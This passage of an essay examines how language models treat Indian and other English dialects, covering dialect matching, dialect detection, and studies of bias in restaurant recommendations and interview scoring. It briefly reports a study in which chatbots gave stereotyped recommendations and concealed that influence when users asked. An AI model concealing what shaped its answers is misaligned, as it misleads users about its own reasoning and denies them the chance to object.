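Separating spelling and vocabulary from grammar resolves much of the disagreement. *Colour*, *lakh* and *prepone* belong to the English of Indian newspapers and offices, so a model that uses them with an Indian reader is following an educated standard rather than imitating an accent. The emphatic "only" belongs mostly to conversation between people who know each other. By default, a model should therefore follow the user's spelling and vocabulary but avoid informal grammar, unless the user asks for something like a chatty message to a cousin in Indian English.

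Critics could fairly object that this only replaces an American standard with that of educated Indians. People whose everyday English is very different from newspaper English would still get replies in a variety that isn't their own. Smith and colleagues argue that no single behavior is correct for every user, and that a few companies now choose for speakers who have no say. A setting that lets people choose would partly answer this objection.

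Kou and colleagues' work suggests that such a setting is feasible. When asked to reply in the user's variety, OLMo 2 7B used African American English features at 57 percent of their rate in authentic text, compared with 1 percent by default.

Training a model to match users' dialect without being asked is harder. After Kou and colleagues added many preference examples that rewarded African American or Singaporean English, a small model began using dialect in its replies to standard English speakers. Its replies to Singaporean requests used between 1.07 and 9.47 times as many of the trained features as the users had, depending on the training run. A second set of examples also penalized replies that used more dialect than the user did, or any dialect with standard English speakers. With these examples, the model matched users' dialect more closely, without a detectable increase in dialect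 for standard English speakers.

### When dialect becomes a clue about the person

A model that recognizes Indian English can interpret "passed out" correctly, but it can also guess where the writer comes from and treat the writer differently. Demszky and colleagues needed only a few sentence pairs to train detectors that could also rank documents by dialect density and tell Indian conversations from American ones. Because density varies with social class, an employer could use the same method to sort applicants by class without asking them about it.

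Dialect can also affect a model's answers when the model hasn't been asked to detect it. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with restaurants and products. The researchers wrote 30 questions on each topic, using Multi-VALUE to make Indian English and Southern American English versions and ChatGPT to make a version that mixes Hindi and English. For the restaurant questions, six open models each picked 20 restaurants from a list of 100 Indian and 100 American ones. The researchers repeated each question with 20 different lists.

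| Model | Extra Indian restaurants, Indian English | Extra Indian restaurants, Hindi-English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.1 | No significant increase |

The figures are averages out of 20 picks, compared with the Southern American version. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Indian wording alone changed nearly a fifth of the list. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B showed no significant difference between dialects, and the smaller gpt-oss 20B picked fewer Indian restaurants for the Hindi-English questions. No product category shifted in the same direction between Indian and American wording in all three model families.

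The main problem is the baseline, Southern American English, which may itself steer a model toward American restaurants. Without a standard English version, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the Indian wording. Venkateswaran and colleagues also dropped every reply that did not contain exactly 20 names, and their test statistics suggest they kept only a few hundred to about 1,100 of the 3,600 possible replies in each family. The main Mistral test also has a misprint. Its printed F statistic of 1.73 would give a probability of about 0.18, not the reported value below 0.0001. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch.

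Even if the numbers are right, the extra Indian restaurants are not obviously unfair. An Indian student in Atlanta might welcome them, or might be tired of people assuming that Indians want Indian food. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots gave Americans racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their identity or only revealed it indirectly. The replies hid this influence when users asked about it. The researchers want chatbots to disclose when a user's identity has shaped a recommendation, which would at least let the student in Atlanta object.

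Unequal treatment can do more harm in hiring. For *Invisible Filters* (2025), Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score transcripts of 100 Indian and 100 British job interviews, with names and cities removed. The Indian transcripts scored lower on all four qualities, including how hirable the candidate seemed, and a gap remained after they controlled for features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region made no significant difference.

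But the two groups differed in more than dialect. The Indians were students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university, while half of the British group were 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. A small speech recognition model produced the transcripts, and any mistakes it made with Indian accents would have counted against the Indian candidates. To isolate dialect, the researchers would need to compare the same answers in both kinds of English.

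Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind for African American English in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, using 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning in that dialect and in standard English. Models rated the dialect tweets lower on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The gap grew when models saw both tweets together, as they would when ranking applicants, and grew further when the prompt named the dialect. By contrast, human raters in the earlier experiment by Sap and colleagues became less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its dialect. If models react to Indian English as they do to African American English, telling a model that an applicant speaks it could make the model's judgment more biased.

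A workable rule would let a model use dialect to figure out what a sentence means, but not to guess what the person is like or wants. The cover letter request depends on what "passed out" means in India, so the model needs to recognize that usage. A request for a good place to eat means the same in every dialect, so the answer should not change with the grammar. Developers could test this by giving a model the same requests in both dialects and counting how often the answers differ in substance.

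Under this rule, an Indian student who does want Indian food has to type the extra word, and some users would prefer a model that guesses. A language setting such as "English (India)" would reduce the need to guess about spelling and vocabulary, but not about what someone wants for dinner.
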